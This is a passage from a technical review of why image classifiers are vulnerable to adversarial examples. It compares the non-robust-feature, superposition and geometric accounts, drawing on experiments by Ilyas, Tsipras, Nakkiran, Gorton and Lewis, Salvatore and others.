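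Ilyas and colleagues also connect the result to the transfer of attacks between networks. They trained five architectures on the next-class set. Those that learned most from it were the ones most often fooled by attacks designed for the original ResNet-50, as one would expect if attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

### Training on a robustified set

The other experiment removes non-robust features from the images. The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and recorded the activity g(x) in its last layer before the output for each training image x. They then took a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise

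$$\lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The result, x_r, produces nearly the same activity as x in the robust network and keeps x's label. Anything else left from the starting image is unrelated to that label, so the new set should contain only the features that a robust network uses. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
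|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the robustified set gave a network some robustness, although the training included no attacks. Ordinary training therefore does not produce fragile networks on every dataset. However, the network kept less than a third of the source network's robustness at the larger budget. The result shows that robustness can come from the training data, but the method does not save computation, because building the images requires an adversarially trained network.

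### One strong feature and many weak ones

Adversarial training cost the network in the table more than four points of clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already built a small mathematical model in which such a loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
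- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that maximises clean accuracy will rely on this average and largely ignore the strong feature.

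An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

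$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The limit arises because some attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs of the other class. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class, while the strong feature is still right in 95% of cases. The weak and strong features also disagree in 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are right. A classifier with 1% clean error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these ordinary inputs. Because it can't distinguish them from the attacked inputs with the same disagreement, it also gets at most a fifth of those attacked inputs right. A fifth of 95% gives the limit of 19%.

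More training data would not loosen this bound, because it concerns the distribution itself. But photographs may not resemble the model. Ilyas and colleagues describe a different distribution in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. They also trained ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST using only the pixels that correlated well with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training, and adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

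### The 2019 objections

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of responses to Ilyas and colleagues, several with new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether robust features had leaked into the relabelled sets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, gave a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves the feature 0.1 towards the assigned label, which creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn from.

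Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 23.5% after training on the random-label images and 6.81% after training on the next-class images. Part of the random-label result therefore comes from robust features, and a better probe might show that they contribute more. Robust features do not account for the next-class result, because they push accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

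Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the labels carry information about the network that produced them. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91% of the digits correctly.

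Engstrom and colleagues accept the word distillation but argue that the first network passes features to the second. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because many frog pictures are green, and a second network trained on that label would then learn that green suggests a frog. This is a reasonable reading of Wallace's result, and it also shows how his experiment differs from the next-class one. His mislabelled images contain visible cues that favour the wrong label, while the visible cues in the next-class set work against the correct test answer.

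Nakkiran (2019) posed the most serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building attacks that carry no useful features. He trained ten extra networks on the same task, then changed each image so that the target network gave the wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one. He compared this attack with ordinary PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 by repeating the next-class experiment with both.

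| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Test images given the next class instead | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attacks fooled the target network almost every time, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. It matched the visible shapes to the wrong labels and called most dogs frogs. The PGD column also supports Ilyas and colleagues less strongly than their own result does, because at this budget even the PGD-trained network classified images by their visible shapes more often than by the perturbations. With an ℓ2 attack, the perturbations had the larger effect, and the network chose the correct class 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3%.

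Nakkiran also produced a vulnerable network from data with no fragile pattern. His images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

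Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so repairing defects such as overfitting will not eliminate them all. They add that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. Both results are expected if attacks transfer because networks share features. There is good evidence that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but none of these experiments measures how many of a network's failures belong to each kind.

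### Usefulness under other training objectives

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to calling a pattern useful because it helps with a single task. An attacker who stamps the same meaningless mark on every training image of a class also creates a pattern that predicts the label. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several training objectives, and tested four:

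- Supervised learning trains a network to predict labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give two altered copies of one image similar internal representations.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training has it restore images that the researchers have blurred with random noise.

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust image sets with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, using supervised networks to extract the features. They trained a network on each set under each of four training objectives, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same objective gave with ordinary images, and took the lowest of the four ratios for each set. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts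 that suit one training objective. Attacks built against networks trained under one objective also rarely transferred to networks trained under another.

This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without refuting it, because they defined usefulness as correlation with the label. The test also favours robust features, because the non-robust patterns came from a supervised network, and a contrastive network may have fragile patterns of its own that this method would not extract. Still, the poor transfer between objectives counts against the stronger idea that fragile patterns are present in the images and any capable learner will find them, since the training objective affects which ones a network learns.

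Li and colleagues also questioned the robustified set. Networks trained on it under the three self-supervised objectives, which use no labels, had little robustness to AutoAttack, and the supervised network had only limited robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their own networks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, but allowed only small ℓ2 perturbations. Their result shows that the choice of training images affects robustness, but not that robust features are enough to make a network robust.

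### How overlapping features create a weakness

The accounts so far concern which features a network learns. Another line of work concerns how it stores them. Researchers often describe the activity in one layer of a network as a sum of directions, with one direction for each feature:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here v_i is the direction for feature i and a_i is how strongly the input activates it. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for 500 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can hold many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition. To read off feature j, the network projects the activity onto its direction. With every direction scaled to length 1, the result is

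$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so this interference stays small, and the network can learn a negative offset that cancels it.

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary image might activate two of them fully, which adds 0.2 to the target's reading, and an offset of −0.3 removes it. An attacker instead moves each of the 100 by 0.05. The target's reading rises by

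$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

which exceeds the offset, so the network responds as if the target were present. Moving the target directly by 0.05 would have raised its reading by only 0.05. The arithmetic is that of the linear classifier attack, with features in place of pixels. An attacker can also repeat the trick at each layer.

### Tests in small models and in ResNet18

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition causes vulnerability. The experiment used a toy model from Elhage and colleagues (2022), a network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network stores more features when each one is rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appear.

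Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features shared a dimension in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, but they argue that this should make the models with more superposition look less vulnerable than they are, because rarer features leave an attacker fewer active units to work through.

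They then reversed the experiment by adversarially training the models. Superposition fell, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary model as in a robust one. Many robust models were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because they could not set the amount of superposition directly. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. To each version they fitted sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say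 they can think of no other cause. However, adversarial training might also concentrate the activity in fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild however much the features overlapped.

In the same study, ordinary images activated about 126 features in the network's last stage, images attacked with PGD about 351, and images attacked in a single step about 128. The PGD figure fits the idea that attackers exploit many features at once, but the one-step figure gives it little support.

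Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In their artificial task each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A computer can therefore recalculate the true label after any change, which no one can do for photographs. The network must squeeze the classes into fewer dimensions, for example 30 classes into 10. To push an answer from class j to class k, the best ℓ2 attack changes each input belonging to class i in proportion to

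$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$$

where w_i is the direction for class i. If the directions were at right angles, only the inputs for j and k would change. With overlap, the attack also alters inputs for unrelated classes, and a person looking at the changes would find them arbitrary.

The attacks that PGD found matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. This is unsurprising in a network with only linear layers, because gradients there lead almost straight to the best attack. The result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between two models rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also report that attacks on image classifiers with an added narrow layer have the structure their theory predicts. They conclude that superposition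 is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. He used the toy model of Gorton and Lewis but decided in advance that 30 of the 100 features would be robust, multiplying them by 6.0, and that the other 70 would be non-robust, multiplying them by 0.2. He then trained models at four levels of feature rarity. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features every time, while the ordinary models dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store.

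Elimadi's set-up makes this outcome likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average size of an input, and the 30 large features account for nearly all of that size. At the highest level of rarity, the budget is roughly 0.9, while an active small feature has a value of about 0.19. The attacker can swamp any small feature, so a model gains little by storing it. The small features are also non-robust only because they are faint. The model reconstructs its input and predicts no labels, so the set-up does not involve usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues define it. Elimadi calls his version an approximation and names tests on real networks as the next step.

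### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both accounts treat vulnerability as a side effect of something that improves ordinary performance, either using every predictive pattern or storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Both therefore predict that making a model more robust will lower its clean accuracy somewhat. They also give compatible explanations of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features and may arrange them in similar ways.

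The two explanations make different predictions about a network with room for every feature. If overlap is the main cause, separating the features should make the network robust, even with ordinary training. If the data contain useful patterns that a small change can reverse, separating the features would not help. The model of Tsipras and colleagues is an example of the second case, because each weak feature has its own input and nothing overlaps, yet the attack reduces accuracy from above 99% to below 1%. A test on real images would have to reduce overlap without removing features. Widening a layer might not reduce overlap, since the network could use the extra room to store more features. Stevinson and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse, narrowing a layer to increase overlap, but a narrow layer can also lose information.

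The accounts also differ on what an attack adds to an image. If the attack exploits non-robust features, a change that turns "dog" into "frog" should contain patterns found in real pictures of frogs. If it exploits interference, the change may contain patterns unrelated to frogs that overlap with that network's representation of "frog". The success of new architectures on the relabelled images favours the feature account. Gorton and Lewis can also explain it, but only if the new networks arrange their features much as the attacked network did. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks would fit interference specific to one network, although overfitting could also produce them.

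Neither account fits his black and white images, because their one useful feature is robust and a network does not need to crowd it together with other features. The network became fragile because it bent the boundary between its two classes around the mislabelled training images.

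## The view that the shape of a network's class regions is to blame

The bent boundary in Nakkiran's network is an example of badly shaped class regions. Any classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example exists wherever the region of a wrong class comes within the budget ε of an ordinary image. Some researchers look for the cause of vulnerability in the shape of these regions. Part of their work is purely geometric and concerns whether any classifier could have better regions, because a network's regions are a flaw in that network only if better ones are possible.

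### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which one the point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a version of PGD that stays on the sphere still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer together than 1.25.

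This happens because of concentration of measure, the tendency of most of a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that isn't too small. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator, for any choice of north pole.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, and that all its errors lie in a cap around the north pole. This arrangement keeps them as far as possible from other points on average. To hold 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 from an error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

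$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. To double the distance in the example, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Networks of three different designs came close to this limit, so on this task vulnerability follows from a small error rate, whatever the architecture. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One of the three designs, a small network suited to the task, became such a classifier when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it again made no errors on random tests, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong, and it had adversarial examples.

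The proof assumes that data is spread evenly over a sphere, but images are not. To check how much this matters on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. Such a large distance is possible because digits vary far more in some directions than in others. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so on MNIST the error rate doesn't force the errors to be that close.

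Geometry alone can still produce adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that they exist in several kinds of convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, when the weights are random. An untrained network has learned no predictive patterns, so non-robust features can't explain its vulnerability. Trained networks may be vulnerable for a different reason.

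### A bound for images with pixels between 0 and 1

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument from the sphere to a cube with one dimension for each pixel value. Take any classifier and any class c to which it assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

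$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U_c is the highest density the class reaches in the cube. It equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the whole cube, in which case the formula gives 99.97% for ε = 1.

The guarantee depends on U_c, which nobody knows for photographs. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 class varied evenly over only half its range. U_c would then be 2^3072, and the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing, for any ε below about 18. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. Photographs are surely far more concentrated than this hypothetical class, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

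The same formula holds for ℓ∞ attacks, but their budgets are so small that the bound is vacuous at 8/255, even when U_c is 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the cube nearly attain the bound, so a better proof would not improve it much. A classifier could also avoid the bound by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, but an attacker could then push images into that region.

Shafahi and colleagues use MNIST digits, enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, to argue that having many pixels does not in itself make images hard to classify robustly. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's ℓ2 size, so enlargement makes the task no harder in principle. Ordinary networks still became more fragile as the digits grew, which suggests a weakness in training.

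Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. Networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U_c and so tightens the limit on every classifier. That is plausible, but a comparison of trained networks cannot separate the effect of the limit from the effect of training.

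### How far apart the classes lie

A robust classifier cannot exist if images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, because the balls of radius ε around them overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers.

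| Collection | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.063 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.063 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, after the researchers removed a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST budget is only 0.1, but the MNIST distance is also more than twice the more usual 0.3.

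Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. It measures the distance from an input to each class and returns the nearest class. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from the set of cats and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays "cat". For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the standard budget.

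In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, attacked inputs of one class coincide with ordinary inputs of the other. This does not happen among the CIFAR-10 photographs at a perturbation size of 8/255, which counts against reading the model as a description of the benchmarks.

However, the classifier in the proof needs to know every image that belongs to each class. A real network has a finite training set, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to learn it. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with the most robust methods performed much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. They conclude that the loss of clean accuracy comes from current methods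 and is not inherent in the task.

The separation also holds only for the photographs in the collections. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, raters saw a different animal or vehicle in some attacked images, and all of those images were within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 test photograph. If a class includes every image that people would give its label, the classes are much closer together than Yang's table suggests. A classifier that kept its original answer everywhere within that distance of such a photograph would make an invariance error.

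### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to represent a robust solution. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of ℓ2 distance moved by the input. If it is small, no small change to an image can alter the output much. They consider n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p adjustable parameters. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels warrants, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

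$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are enough to fit n training examples with d-dimensional inputs, but the model's Lipschitz constant is then at least around √d. To fit them smoothly, the model needs about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen independently of the data. By concentration of measure, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional space, so the probability that it matches n noisy labels is only roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

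Bubeck and Sellke assume that the parameters have bounded size and affect the output smoothly, that the inputs show the same kind of concentration as points on a sphere (or are a mixture of groups that do), and that the labels contain some randomness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later dropped the assumption about concentration. The conclusion does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, as with Nakkiran's network, which was robust until it fitted the wrong labels.

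Applying the law to real images requires an "effective" dimension, because photographs fill only a small part of the pixel space. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke use a value between 15 and 150. With 60,000 training images, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, which roughly matches the 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ at which the networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, against 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time, and suggest that the networks may simply be too small for robust ImageNet models to exist.

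They call this discussion highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure shows why, since it assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which multiplied by 1.4 × 10⁷ images gives 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. A higher dimension may be justified, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The theorem also concerns ℓ2 distance and training error, while benchmarks mostly report ℓ∞ robustness on test images. It gives only a necessary condition, so a network with nd parameters need not be smooth.

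### The perceptual manifold

None of these arguments shows that robust classification of photographs is impossible at the usual budgets, so the problem may lie in the regions that networks learn. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that these regions extend in far too many directions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs the network assigns to that class with a probability above a chosen threshold. They argue that if the manifold for "truck" extends through almost every dimension of pixel space, part of it will pass close to any given photograph, including photographs of cats.

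Nobody can list the members of such a set, so the researchers sample it by gradient ascent:

1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability with respect to each pixel value.
3. Take a step along the gradient and cut off any value below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until the probability passes the threshold, and keep the resulting image.

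This is much like targeted PGD with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They collected up to a million images per class and estimated the dimension of each collection in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ_i of the collection along its principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

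If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Directions in which the images vary only slightly add little to the ratio. For example, ten directions with variance 1 and 3,062 directions with variance 0.001 give a ratio of 17, although the images vary in all 3,072.

The other estimate, two nearest neighbours (2NN), uses only local distances. For each image, it divides the distance to the second-nearest image by the distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension d, the chance that this ratio exceeds m is m^(−d), so its median is about 1.07 for d = 10 and 1.005 for d = 150. Fitting the observed ratios to this formula gives d. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and too few samples make the estimate too low. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their 2NN figures for networks as lower bounds.

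### From 3,060 dimensions to 250

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 10, and the 2NN estimate was about 24. CLIP, which matches images with captions, gave similar results on images of the same size. The images it matched with a cat had a participation ratio of 2,650 and a 2NN estimate of at least 412, compared with 10 and 21 for photographs of cats.

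The researchers also gave CLIP a caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and gradient ascent found images that CLIP confidently matched with it. These images looked like noise, as did the ones found for "a photo of a bedroom". A caption therefore doesn't need a meaning to have a region of this kind, and the region's size probably has more to do with how CLIP handles unfamiliar inputs than with what it has learned about bedrooms.

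Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had already found nearly full-dimensional regions with a different method in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*. They took a random flat slice through the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, starting at a training image of another class, and searched only within that slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of 50%. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, whereas two lines usually miss. By the same reasoning, if slices of d dimensions are just large enough to hit a region reliably, the region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

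Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension, and tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, but even for the most robust networks it averaged about 250 when measured by participation ratio and about 150 when estimated by 2NN. On ImageNet, where images have 150,528 values, the participation ratio was at least 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. Robust networks again had lower values than the ordinary one.

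Individual classes differ widely from these averages. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and people can recognise the animals in images sampled from them. Most other samples, even from robust networks, look like noise. The directions in which robust networks' regions vary most match those of natural images barely better than chance, so a region can lose most of its dimensions and still extend in directions unlike those of natural images.

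One of these networks fits the explanation poorly. Its participation ratios ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, yet its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43%. If a nearly full-dimensional region came close to every image, an attacker could have turned almost any picture into a "frog" within the budget, and the network could not have reached that accuracy.

### Distance in the ellipsoid model

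Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and closeness with a simplified model. They treat a region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a pixel space with D, and calculate the squared ℓ2 distance to it from a random image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i^2}$$

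The r_i are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, and R is their root mean square. The 6 appears because two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid's size reduces the distance in the d directions it spans, but the whole difference remains in the other D − d directions.

For D = 3,072 the formula gives these values:

| Dimension d | Radius R | Expected squared distance |
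|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 511 |
| 3,060 | 0.5 | 490 |
| 3,060 | 16 | 45 |
| 3,060 | 22.6 or more | 2 |

The largest ball that fits inside the cube of possible images has a radius of 0.5, and a ball of radius 16 has about the same variance in each direction as random noise. The first two rows differ by only 4%. Adding 3,050 dimensions to a region hardly brings it closer to a random image unless the region is also wide in those dimensions. The model therefore supports a claim about dimension and width together, rather than about dimension alone.

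The researchers also measured how far gradient ascent travelled from noise to reach each region. The squared distance was near zero for the regions of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. The model's maximum is D/6, or 512, so it matches the trend better than the measured values. The measured distances are too long because gradient ascent does not find the nearest point in a region. Starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances to the "truck" region, and the two measurements agreed closely across networks.

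These distances are much larger than the attacks. A change of 8/255 to every value has a squared ℓ2 length of 3. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues was among the 18, and attacks of that size overturned its correct answer on about a fifth of the test images. An average distance in the hundreds is little evidence about the photographs that lie near a boundary. An attacker also only needs to change the label, which can take a much smaller change than reaching the region where the network is highly confident in the other class.

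### Photographs and everything people would recognise

The figure of about 10 describes natural photographs, whereas the network's figure describes every image it would assign to a class. People also recognize objects in many images that aren't natural photographs. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after faint noise is added in any direction, so the set of images people would call cats extends at least slightly in all 3,072 dimensions. Strictly speaking, then, its dimension is as high as any network's.

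This objection only partly undermines the participation ratio, because the ratio gives little weight to faint variation. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in ten directions with a total variance of 150. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.4. But people also recognise a cat that fills half the picture when the other half is random noise. If the cat's half keeps half the original variance, in ten directions, the ratio for such pictures is about 72, not far below the 80 of the robust network's deer region.

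A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to people, starting from noise and changing it until someone sees a cat. The resulting image would probably still contain much of the noise. Ordinary networks would still look very different from people, because their samples show no animal at all. But the gap between the most robust networks and human perception is much less certain than a comparison of 250 with 10 suggests.

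### What sampling from noise measures

Gradient ascent stops as soon as the probability passes the threshold, so it finds images at the edge of the region nearest its starting point. A good network's truck region also contains real photographs of trucks, but a search that starts from noise will almost never reach them. The samples may therefore misrepresent the region.

For an ordinary network, the starting noise largely determines the result. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. If each image moves only a short way before the network becomes confident, the collection keeps the statistics of the noise, so we would expect a value of about 3,060. The finding still matters because it means that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies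 as a truck. But the two successful predictions, about dimension and about distance, are less independent than they look, because a short path leaves the participation ratio high almost automatically and only a long path can lower it much. The slices of Fort and colleagues are better evidence on dimension because they do not depend on how a set of samples is spread.

### Whether lower dimension makes a network robust

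The link between dimension and robust accuracy is a correlation across networks that other researchers had already trained. Adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the higher robust accuracy. It penalises reliance on fragile patterns, and a network that does not rely on them needs a larger, more visible change before it classifies an image as a truck. Gradient ascent then has to move the noise further and in fewer directions, which lowers the measured dimension. If so, non-robust features alone could explain why the entire region shrinks, contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues argue.

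Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation for milder disturbances. Of the networks they compared, those with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy to random noise and to a standard set of 15 image corruptions such as blur. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension. Training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it, but a network trained that way learns nothing useful about new images, so low dimension doesn't guarantee a better network. The two studies may be compatible, because resisting random noise differs from resisting an attacker and the two groups measured dimension differently.

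None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions. If researchers lowered that dimension directly, without showing the network any attacks, and robust accuracy rose, the result would support the geometric explanation much more strongly than the correlation does.

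## The view that robust models need more data

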